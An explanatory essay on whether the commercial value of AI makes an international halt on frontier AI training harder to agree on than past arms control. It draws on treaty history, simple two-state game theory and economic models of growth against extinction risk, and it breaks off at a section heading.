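# AI's civilian economic value as an obstacle to an international halt

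## Why does commercial value matter to an agreement to halt AI development?

In an international halt on AI development, governments would agree to stop companies and laboratories on their territory from building AI systems more capable than existing ones. No such agreement is in force. The people who have drafted versions of one mostly fear that humans could lose control of AI far beyond human ability, and they have borrowed heavily from arms control, the treaties and informal understandings by which states limit weapons.

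Arms control has mostly dealt with things like warheads, missiles and nerve gas. Frontier AI models differ from these because companies sell them to the public. A government that signed a halt would give up future products and the growth they might bring, as well as any military edge. It is unclear whether this makes a halt harder to reach than any past agreement on weapons.

### What a halt would stop

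A developer first trains a model and then runs it. In training, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. A large training run can last months. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference.

Frontier training is the computation that produces models more capable than any existing ones. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so researchers often go by the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has classed a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its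 mid-2026 figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The simplest halt is a ceiling on that number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a worked example with a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

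These ceilings are far below the compute used to train today's frontier models. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than ten times the limit. Under this draft, a company could keep selling its existing models, but it could not train a replacement of similar size or train the existing ones much further.

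The draft would let much civilian use of AI continue. It permits continued use of existing models and explicitly exempts narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars. The coalition's technical body could also authorise some specialised training runs, including for medical purposes.

Restricting research as well as compute would affect companies that sell AI much more than a ceiling on compute alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. If that rate held, a training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would match the capability of one of Grok 4's size in a little under six years. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*,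 considers a ceiling on compute alone and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. A company's products would improve more slowly under that ceiling, but would more or less stop improving if research were restricted too.

### Dual-use technology and four kinds of restraint

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's export controls on dual-use items cover software and know-how as well as goods, and the control list runs from nuclear materials to lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment, according to a summary by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Even among dual-use technologies, AI is an extreme case. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with landmines and missiles because AI has countless non-military applications.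 It concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses might work.

Governments can restrain a technology like this in several ways, and the commercial cost differs a great deal between them.

Countries can agree to ban one use of a technology while allowing others. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but armies may not use it against enemy troops, an arrangement that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls perverse. The ban costs manufacturers little because police still buy tear gas.

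States that joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions gave up developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but kept the underlying technology. Treaties that cap the number of weapons are a milder form of the same restriction. The businesses that lose from these agreements are arms manufacturers, whose main customers are governments.

States can deny a technology to other countries. Since 2018 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced semiconductors to China, partly to preserve American technological leadership, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Exporters lose foreign sales under such a policy, but development at home continues, and protecting that development may be the policy's whole purpose.

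Governments can also stop development at home by forbidding their own firms to make a product. The firms then lose the product, and their customers lose whatever they would have done with it. A halt on frontier training is this kind of restraint. It would probably also require some denial of technology to other states, since Scher and colleagues want export controls on AI chips against states that stay outside the agreement. But a government's willingness to keep chips from a rival is poor evidence that it would also restrain its own companies.

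### The claim and the reply

Commercial value may make a halt to AI development harder to agree on than past limits on weapons. Hydrogen bombs had no consumer market during the Cold War, so when governments agreed to limit them, no household lost a service it was used to, and negotiators could concentrate on military advantage and the danger of war. A treaty on frontier AI would limit a technology that people use to write software, search for drugs and do science. More firms build it into their work every year, so the economic loss from stopping grows while governments deliberate. If this is right, a halt would require something of states that no weapons treaty has required, and the record of arms control gives little reason for optimism.

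People who favour a halt acknowledge that it would have economic costs. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI and costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their proposal. Finke describes the problem as combining a risk of extinction like that from nuclear or biological weapons with a short-term economic sacrifice like that from environmental regulation. Commercial pressure would also continue after an agreement was signed. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would loosen the limits, whether or not they respect its intent.

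CNAS reviews two earlier attempts to explain why some arms control succeeds, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Between them they name fourteen criteria, including a weapon's effectiveness, how widely armies have deployed it and how the public regards it. Neither lists commercial value, a gap that fits the pessimistic view. Commercial value may never have mattered much for weapons, or people who study weapons may have had little reason to look for it.

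Critics of the pessimistic view reply that restraint on weapons has coexisted with large civilian industries for half a century. Their main evidence is three bodies of rules.

The best known is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy.

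The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to give up chemical weapons entirely. Toxic chemicals remain lawful for industrial, agricultural, medical and other peaceful purposes, as long as their types and quantities fit the purpose, according to definitions published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention.

Export-control regimes are informal groups of supplier states that coordinate their national licensing of sensitive goods by consensus. SIPRI counts four: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological items (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use goods (1996).

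So dual use on its own does not rule out restraint. The drafters also plainly had industry in mind. UNODA's text requires safeguards to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development, and the chemical convention contains nearly the same words, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development* shows. But if negotiators reached these agreements by leaving industry mostly alone, we can learn little from them about a treaty that would have to take away a product people want.

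### Sector value and forbidden value

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the economic worth of a whole civilian industry (its sector value) with the part of that worth that an agreement would prohibit or delay (its forbidden value).

A treaty can ban products of little commercial value without shutting down the valuable industry that could make them. Chemical companies make fertiliser, plastics and medicines, which together are worth an enormous amount. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves that industry operating and mainly bans things like nerve agents, which have hardly any peaceful demand, so the ban removes almost no commercial value. Its definition of a weapons plant even includes a rough test of civilian worth. The definition covers plants that make the most dangerous listed chemicals, as well as plants that make any other chemical with a potential weapons use and no permitted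 use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

Both arguments look weaker once sector value is separated from forbidden value. The claim that AI is worth far more to the economy than warheads ever were compares the sector value of AI with the forbidden value of a nuclear treaty. The AI industry should instead be compared with the civilian nuclear industry, which the NPT allowed to continue. The optimist makes the opposite mistake. The thriving chemical industry shows that states will accept a ban with a small forbidden value, but not whether they would accept a ban with a large one.

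For AI, the forbidden value is the difference between what the industry would be worth without an agreement and what it would be worth with one. The revenue from existing models falls mostly on the permitted side, and so do the narrow applications. On the other side are the models that nobody has trained yet, and the investments that people have made in the expectation of them. (Some of that value is only an advantage over competitors, which would vanish if everyone stopped, so the loss to all countries together may be smaller than the sum of what each thinks it is giving up.)

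How much commercial value a halt would forbid depends heavily on its design. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to require an international agency's approval for new AI deployments and for training runs above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Such a regime could hold back finished products, so it would forbid more commercial value than a limit on training alone.

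The length of a halt matters about as much. If a drug arrives ten years late, the world still benefits from it, but some patients will have died waiting. Finke observes that most proposals for limiting AI expect the agreement to end because broad restrictions forgo benefits, and recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for going further. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt of decades and would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

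None of this gives a figure for the economic value that a halt would forbid, and that value would be hard to estimate. Nerve agents had existed for more than half a century when negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemists understood their uses well. A government considering a halt has to guess the value of models that do not exist. Finke assumes, for the sake of analysis, that the signatories would all expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Real governments might not agree even on that, so they could differ widely on how much they would lose by signing the same draft.

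## Why can a mutual halt cost more than mutual disarmament?

When two rivals scrap the same weapon, much of what each gives up is an advantage over the other, so those losses cancel out. The loss of civilian benefits is mostly not offset in this way. For example, if two countries both stop developing a new medicine, both go without it.

A very simple game between two states illustrates how much this matters. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out most of what makes real negotiations hard.

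### The game

Each state either develops a technology or halts. A state that develops it gains civilian value c. If only one state develops it, that state also gains a relative advantage m, and its rival loses m. Development also exposes both states to an expected loss (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability), which for each state is r if both develop and q if only one does. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

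| | B halts | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −m − q, c + m − q |
| A develops | c + m − q, −m − q | c − r, c − r |

Both states prefer a mutual halt to mutual development if r exceeds c. The relative advantage m does not affect this comparison, because neither state is ahead when both develop. Both sides might therefore be better off without a technology even if it has enormous military value.

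That military value matters again when a state considers cheating. If A halts and B secretly continues, B gets c + m − q instead of 0. To deter B, the expected penalty (the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught) must exceed c + m − q.

Suppose m = 8, r = 5 and q = 3. If both states develop a weapon with little civilian value, c = 1, each gets 1 − 5 = −4. Both would rather halt, and an expected penalty above 1 + 8 − 3 = 6 is enough to deter cheating. If both instead develop a technology that is just as dangerous and just as useful against a rival, but has c = 7, each gets 7 − 5 = 2. A halt would leave both worse off, so neither would want one even if it could be perfectly enforced.

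Game theorists call the weapon's case a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by developing the weapon whether or not the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. The case with c = 7 is a Deadlock, in which both prefer mutual development to a mutual halt. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, held that the idea of cooperation does not apply to Deadlock. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, had used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is likelier when states gain little by exploiting each other and lose a lot by failing to cooperate. A large c makes cooperation less likely because it increases the gain from exploitation and reduces the loss from failing to cooperate.

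People who say that commerce makes an AI halt harder may therefore mean that commercial value makes cheating more tempting, which governments could in principle address with stronger enforcement. Or they may mean that the benefits of AI exceed its dangers, so governments have no reason to sign. Only different estimates of those benefits and dangers, or different terms for the agreement, could answer this second objection.

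### Exempting part of the civilian value

The easiest term to change is how much civilian activity the agreement allows. If it preserves a share a of the civilian value c, each state gets ac under the agreement and c − r without it, so both prefer the agreement when (1 − a)c is less than r. Here c is the sector value from the previous section, and (1 − a)c is the forbidden value. With c = 7 and r = 5, both states prefer the agreement once a exceeds 2/7.

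An agreement on a very valuable technology can therefore make sense if it exempts a bit under a third of the value. This assumes the exempted part is safe. If it carries some danger, that danger is subtracted from r and the required share rises. Whether anyone can separate the safe part of AI from the dangerous part is also a difficult question.

Even with a generous exemption that preserves half of AI's civilian value (a = 1/2), each state gains only 1.5 from a halt, compared with 4 from giving up the weapon. The penalty needed to deter cheating is (1 − a)c + m − q, or 8.5, compared with 6 for the weapon. The temptation to cheat is therefore stronger, but the states would be willing to spend less on deterring it because they gain less from the agreement.

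Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a fuller game in which both countries must pay for monitoring. In this game, a pause on frontier AI can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the worked example, each country gains 1.5 units from a mutual pause, with 0.9 coming from lower catastrophe risk and 0.6 from the money saved by not developing frontier AI.

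Gan's example has no entry for the sales that a country loses while it pauses. Adding one makes a big difference. If the pause cost each country 0.5 units in lost civilian value, its gain would fall to 1.0. On Gan's formulas, deterrence would then require a monitoring system that uncovers a secret programme at a rate of about 0.066 a month, while the countries would pay for a rate of at most 0.037. The pause would not be viable even at the start, although both countries would still prefer it to a race. (Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of this result means more than its size.)

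### What the game leaves out

Some economic value is relative. A government may care about having a larger economy than its rival, or about its firms taking market share from foreign ones. That part of c behaves like m and disappears when both states develop. If 3 of the 7 units are relative, c falls to 4 and m rises to 11. Both states then prefer a halt, since 4 is less than 5. The penalty needed to deter a cheater is still 12, because moving value from c to m does not change their sum. A trade rivalry can therefore make a halt more desirable without making it easier to enforce.

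Weapons can also have a negative c, because warheads and missiles cost money to build and maintain and earn nothing at home. If a weapon costs each state 2 units more than its civilian spin-offs are worth, both would be better off without it even if it posed no danger. AI developers also spend heavily, and Gan counts avoiding that spending as a saving from a pause. But developers expect revenue from their investment, so a pause saves money only to the extent that the investment would have lost money.

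States may also disagree about r. If c = 7, a government that estimates r at 10 expects to gain 3 from a halt, while one that estimates it at 5 expects to lose 2. The first government could in theory pay the second to sign. If both estimate r at 5, both expect to lose from a halt, so neither has a gain from which to pay the other.

Most published games about an AI race focus on this danger and much less on c. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper's formula implies that when evenly matched states face a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, pausing is the best reply to a pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If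 the harm exceeds about 8.9 times that value, a state should pause even if its rival races. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

These thresholds look encouraging for a moratorium, but the model assumes that states lose nothing by waiting. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely and the other still collects the loser's share. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar assumption. In its model, countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military tasks, and one of them is certain to build it either way. The report assumes that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, so the only open question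 is whether each country would cheat.

A second version of the RAND game does include commercial value. In each round, the countries choose between normal development and acceleration, and they earn interim returns until AGI arrives. If AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint can last only when normal development earns higher interim returns than acceleration. That seems doubtful for a technology that companies are already selling. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), finds that risks accumulating on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

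Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. They assume that states put survival first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post from 2026, works out when that holds: a state does not want to build alone once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

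The post's main version assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, so the gains and losses of a mutual race cancel, just as m cancels. A footnote considers the case where losing is less bad than winning is good. Both sides then prefer a race to a pause if the probability of doom is low enough. The result is a Deadlock, as in the game with c = 7, because some of the benefit again remains when both sides develop.

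The size of r compared with c matters more for this topic than whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger are rising, and cite expert letters, opinion polls and the 28-country Bletchley Declaration of 2023. These are decent evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government ranks the danger above the economic gains. A government can sign a declaration without giving up any of those gains.

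### Delay and permanent loss

So far the halt has lasted forever. A temporary one costs much less.

Suppose AI would bring a stream of benefits worth V today, and an agreement postpones the whole stream by T years but otherwise leaves it unchanged. At a discount rate d, the postponed stream is worth V × exp(−dT), so the delay loses a fraction 1 − exp(−dT) of the value. At a 4% discount rate, a two-year delay loses about 7.7% of the value, a ten-year delay about 33%, and a fifty-year delay about 86%. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt lasting decades, which is closer to a permanent loss than to a short pause.

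A delay is worthwhile only if it makes later development safer. If the states wait two years and then face the same danger, they have postponed the harm along with the benefit. With c = 7 and r = 5, developing now is worth 2. Developing in two years must be worth more than 2.17 to justify the wait, so r has to fall below 4.83, or by about 3%. After ten years, r has to be about a fifth lower than it is now. These reductions are fairly modest for a technology that both states would refuse to give up permanently.

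The formula does not count the patients who die waiting. A company that runs out of money during the halt may not reopen, and benefits may move to a country outside the agreement.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates how much value an AI company's customers might lose from a safety delay. The scenario assumes that unrestricted development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path while spare capacity still goes to safety. In the version with the weakest safety research that still meets Gan's limits on risk and delay, the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but 100% of the value over the first two years.

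The difference between two and five years matters politically because a government with an election in two years would see the entire cost and none of the recovery. The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. A pause removes the danger of training stronger models while it lasts, but existing models remain in use and still pose some danger. If the research achieves little, the delay brings little benefit.

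### How much danger is growth worth?

Comparing c with r requires a way to weigh higher incomes against the risk that everyone dies. Jones (2023) offers one in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where a single planner decides for the whole world. The planner has no rival, so m does not appear.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth in consumption per person to g = 10% a year, and that each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately. Society should continue until

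v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives.

If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should run AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, it declines slowly, and society should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached about one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the benefit declines much faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

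If δ is 2%, the ratio is 5. That is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either assumption. Raising δ from 1% to 2% therefore moves the best policy from 40 years of AI use to none. That change is well within anyone's uncertainty, and Jones describes both figures as completely made up.

In a richer version, society faces the extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

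| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For moderately risk-averse people, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. This suggests that the medical benefits lost in a halt deserve more weight than its effect on GDP. It also strengthens the case for exempting medical AI, as Scher and colleagues' draft partly does.

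In the model, the value of life rises with income, so poor people should accept more risk than rich people for the same growth. If governments reason this way, a poor country might refuse a halt that a rich country wants, even if both agree about the danger.

Jones leaves out spending on safety, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen. Houlden's online post *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. The original calculation contained an error, but in the code released with a correction in August 2025, a pause is optimal for some values of the inputs. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the acceptable risks in the table.

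Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Spending that money on a short halt could be justified too, but only if the halt reduced risk more per dollar than safety research does.

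### Faster growth can favour slower adoption

The case for restraint may not weaken as AI's potential economic value grows. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows why, using a model in which each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so society learns by waiting.

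A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη [O/(d − gₒ) + (h − α)N/(d − gₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology. The harm per unit of quality is h, and d is the discount rate.

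In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. They set the discount rate at 4%, the initial probability of disaster at 20% and the old technology's growth at 2%. Harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

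In the two-state game, whatever raises c may also raise r, so a forecast of very fast growth from AI does not by itself show that a halt fails. But this reasoning depends on the harm being large. In sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth makes earlier adoption better. Companies will also tend to adopt too early, because they bear only part of the harm.

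Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about delaying the use of a technology, whereas a halt on frontier training would stop its development. In the model, the technology keeps improving while society waits, so a late adopter gets the improved version. At a 4% discount rate and 3.8% growth, a two-year wait loses only about 0.4% of the technology's gross value. If development itself stops for two years, the loss is the 7.7% calculated earlier. The model's result is therefore better support for slow deployment than for a halt on training.

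They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Gans, an economist who also studies learning about harmful technologies, finds that in many scenarios, holding firms liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Liability is not much use against extinction, because no one would survive to sue. For harms that society can survive, it might preserve more of the civilian value than a halt would.

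## Why does civilian use make cheating harder to detect?

In the two-state game, a penalty deters cheating only if the other side has a good chance of discovering it. Civilian use lowers that chance. A country allowed to build drones for farmers could build armed ones in the same factories, and a satellite photograph of the roof would not show which kind it was building. Inspectors could go inside, but they would also see much that the treaty doesn't cover.

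In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) base a theory of arms control on this conflict. They argue that a treaty must give states enough information to detect violations without disclosing too much about everything else, and that two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to do both. The theory deliberately sets aside politics and the balance of power, so it helps assess whether states that want an agreement could verify it, but is little help in assessing whether they want one.

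### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. A treaty needs more monitoring when the two are harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by how the military and civilian versions look, how much of their production process they share, how states deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to recognise because it has heavy armour and large guns, and a shipyard would need a long time to turn a freighter into one. A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to judge because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

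Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be higher for cheap technologies, because more people can afford them. Integration determines how much harm monitoring does. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also notice flaws in surveillance drones that the treaty does not cover. They may work out how many drones the country could build in a war, and which plants an enemy should bomb first. They may also see the power system of a successful commercial model and describe it to a competitor in their own country.

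An agreement can work only if some level of monitoring is enough to catch serious cheating but no more than the inspected state will tolerate.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: little monitoring needed, and it reveals little | Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections needed, but states can tolerate them | "Dead zone": the inspections needed would reveal more than states will accept |

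### Results across 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. They counted five of these twice because their character changed over time, which made 29 episodes. They scored each episode as high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration, then examined which limits states had negotiated and what obstacles they had faced. To make sure they had included every success, they checked their list against the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. No such complete record exists for failed talks, so for those they relied on histories of negotiations.

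Satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970 were not widely used, and their military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart. States reached agreements on both. The rocket case is fairly persuasive because the United States and the Soviet Union, which made that agreement, had failed to reach one a few years earlier. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both programmes' sites, and the Soviets refused.

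By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. Washington stopped asking for inspections and agreed with Moscow on limits for long-range missiles. Spy satellites had also improved by then, and the two nuclear forces had become more equal. But Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the difference to the design of the rockets and their launch sites.

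In six episodes, military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart but the technology was narrowly used, and states reached agreements in three of them. For chemical and early biological weapons, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only use in war, which is hard to hide. Nuclear agreements relied on inspectors, whom states could admit because inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft from visiting a reactor. The other three episodes, early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, produced no agreement, though Vaynman and Volpe think arms control was unattractive for firearms and hypersonic vehicles anyway.

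In sixteen episodes, more than half of the total, the technology was widely used and its military versions were easy to tell from civilian ones. Most of these episodes involved conventional weapons, which states often limited without any inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleship tonnage and left each country to watch the others' shipyards. When states did allow inspections, they restricted them. The Korean armistice limited inspectors to named ports of entry, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended its inspections after a set period.

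The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

Even with access to a factory, inspectors can struggle to tell what a general-purpose machine is for. After its defeat in the First World War, Germany had to accept Allied inspections of its industry that other countries would have refused. Many of its 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm, Rheinmetall, still managed to produce artillery under the guise of railway work.

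### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved from the best category to the worst in little more than a decade, so it is a useful case for checking the theory in detail.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verification. The United States expected to rely on its own intelligence, which seemed reasonable at the time. Satellites were expensive and specialised, and a weather satellite on a fixed orbit could not quickly become a weapon. Many spy satellites flew over the poles, and in 1969 an American analyst showed that public information about orbits and radio signals was usually enough to identify what kind of spacecraft the Soviets had launched.

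American officials were less confident than Vaynman and Volpe's score of "high" suggests. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* cites declassified papers in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether nuclear weapons were in orbit. Officials acknowledged in a February 1967 memo that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Johnson administration went ahead with the ban despite these doubts because a single hidden bomb would not upset the nuclear balance, and a useful force would need many bombs and a large support operation, which would be very hard to conceal. Orbital bombs also offered little advantage, since missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply.

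Secrecy was also already a problem. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if the treaty required access to satellites. Vaynman and Volpe rate integration as low in this period, but a few very secret spacecraft were enough to make inspection unacceptable.

Spacecraft became more versatile during the 1970s. Crewed space stations and the planned American Space Shuttle could approach other objects in orbit, and a crew could use the same manoeuvre to repair a satellite or wreck it. Satellites also took on many more jobs, for armies in the field and later for shipping companies and surveyors, so inspecting them would have revealed more.

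The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The State Department's *Preface* to its published records says the talks suffered because the two sides disagreed over what counted as an anti-satellite capability and the Soviets insisted on including the Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. Before the talks, a White House committee had recognised that a treaty would be difficult to verify by existing national means, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

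Records from the last round fit the theory less well. By May 1979 the delegations were working on a joint draft and getting closer on which spacecraft it would cover. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow suggests that the hardest remaining issue was a Soviet demand for an exception that would let a state destroy a satellite engaged in "hostile acts". The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* describes a session where the Soviet negotiator argued that a threat from space might leave only minutes to respond, while withdrawing from a treaty would take weeks or months. The American negotiator replied that the exception would legitimise in advance the acts the treaty banned. Inspections could not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about what a state should be allowed to do.

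*ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives other reasons for the failure. The Soviets had a working weapon and the Americans had not yet tested theirs, so a permanent ban on tests might have left the United States behind. The talks never resumed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States refused to ratify the second SALT treaty.

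In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in orbit, including aboard reusable crewed spacecraft. In a White House memo, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance may have prompted the proposal. A second Soviet draft in 1983 would have banned all military use of crewed spacecraft. This was a problem for the United States because the Shuttle also launched the satellites the country used to verify other treaties.

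The Reagan administration declined to negotiate on either draft. In its 1984 report to Congress, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, it warned that verification might require access to American space systems, which could expose protected information and harm civil uses of space. This matches the theory closely. But Reagan's covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), also lists obstacles other than verification, including the threat from Soviet satellites that found targets for Soviet forces. A government that wanted to be able to shoot down those satellites had a reason to reject even a verifiable ban.

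New talks in the late 1980s also failed. Since then, commercial satellites have made the problem harder. In 2018 a British spacecraft tested a net and a harpoon for collecting debris, and similar equipment could disable a working satellite. Vaynman and Volpe add that commercial competition makes states less willing to expose proprietary designs and less able to regulate foreign operators. Commerce probably contributed less to the failure in 1979, because the disputed vehicle belonged to a government agency.

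Even the 1967 ban now looks hard to check. In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in violation of the ban. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, reports that experts meeting in Geneva in May 2026 discussed how to tell a nuclear weapon in orbit from a lawful nuclear power source. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* notes that only a handful of countries have advanced systems for tracking objects in space, so others might not believe what those countries report.

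Some specialists think that verification is blamed too much. Gleason (2024) argues that verification depends on a treaty's terms and the trust between its parties as well as on technology, so negotiators can make it easier by choosing different terms. Harrison (2010), in *Space and Verification*, holds that the major powers preferred to keep their freedom of action, and that agreements limiting specific, observable behaviour could be verified. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend limits on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone. Under such limits, however, other states may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

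### Limits of the evidence

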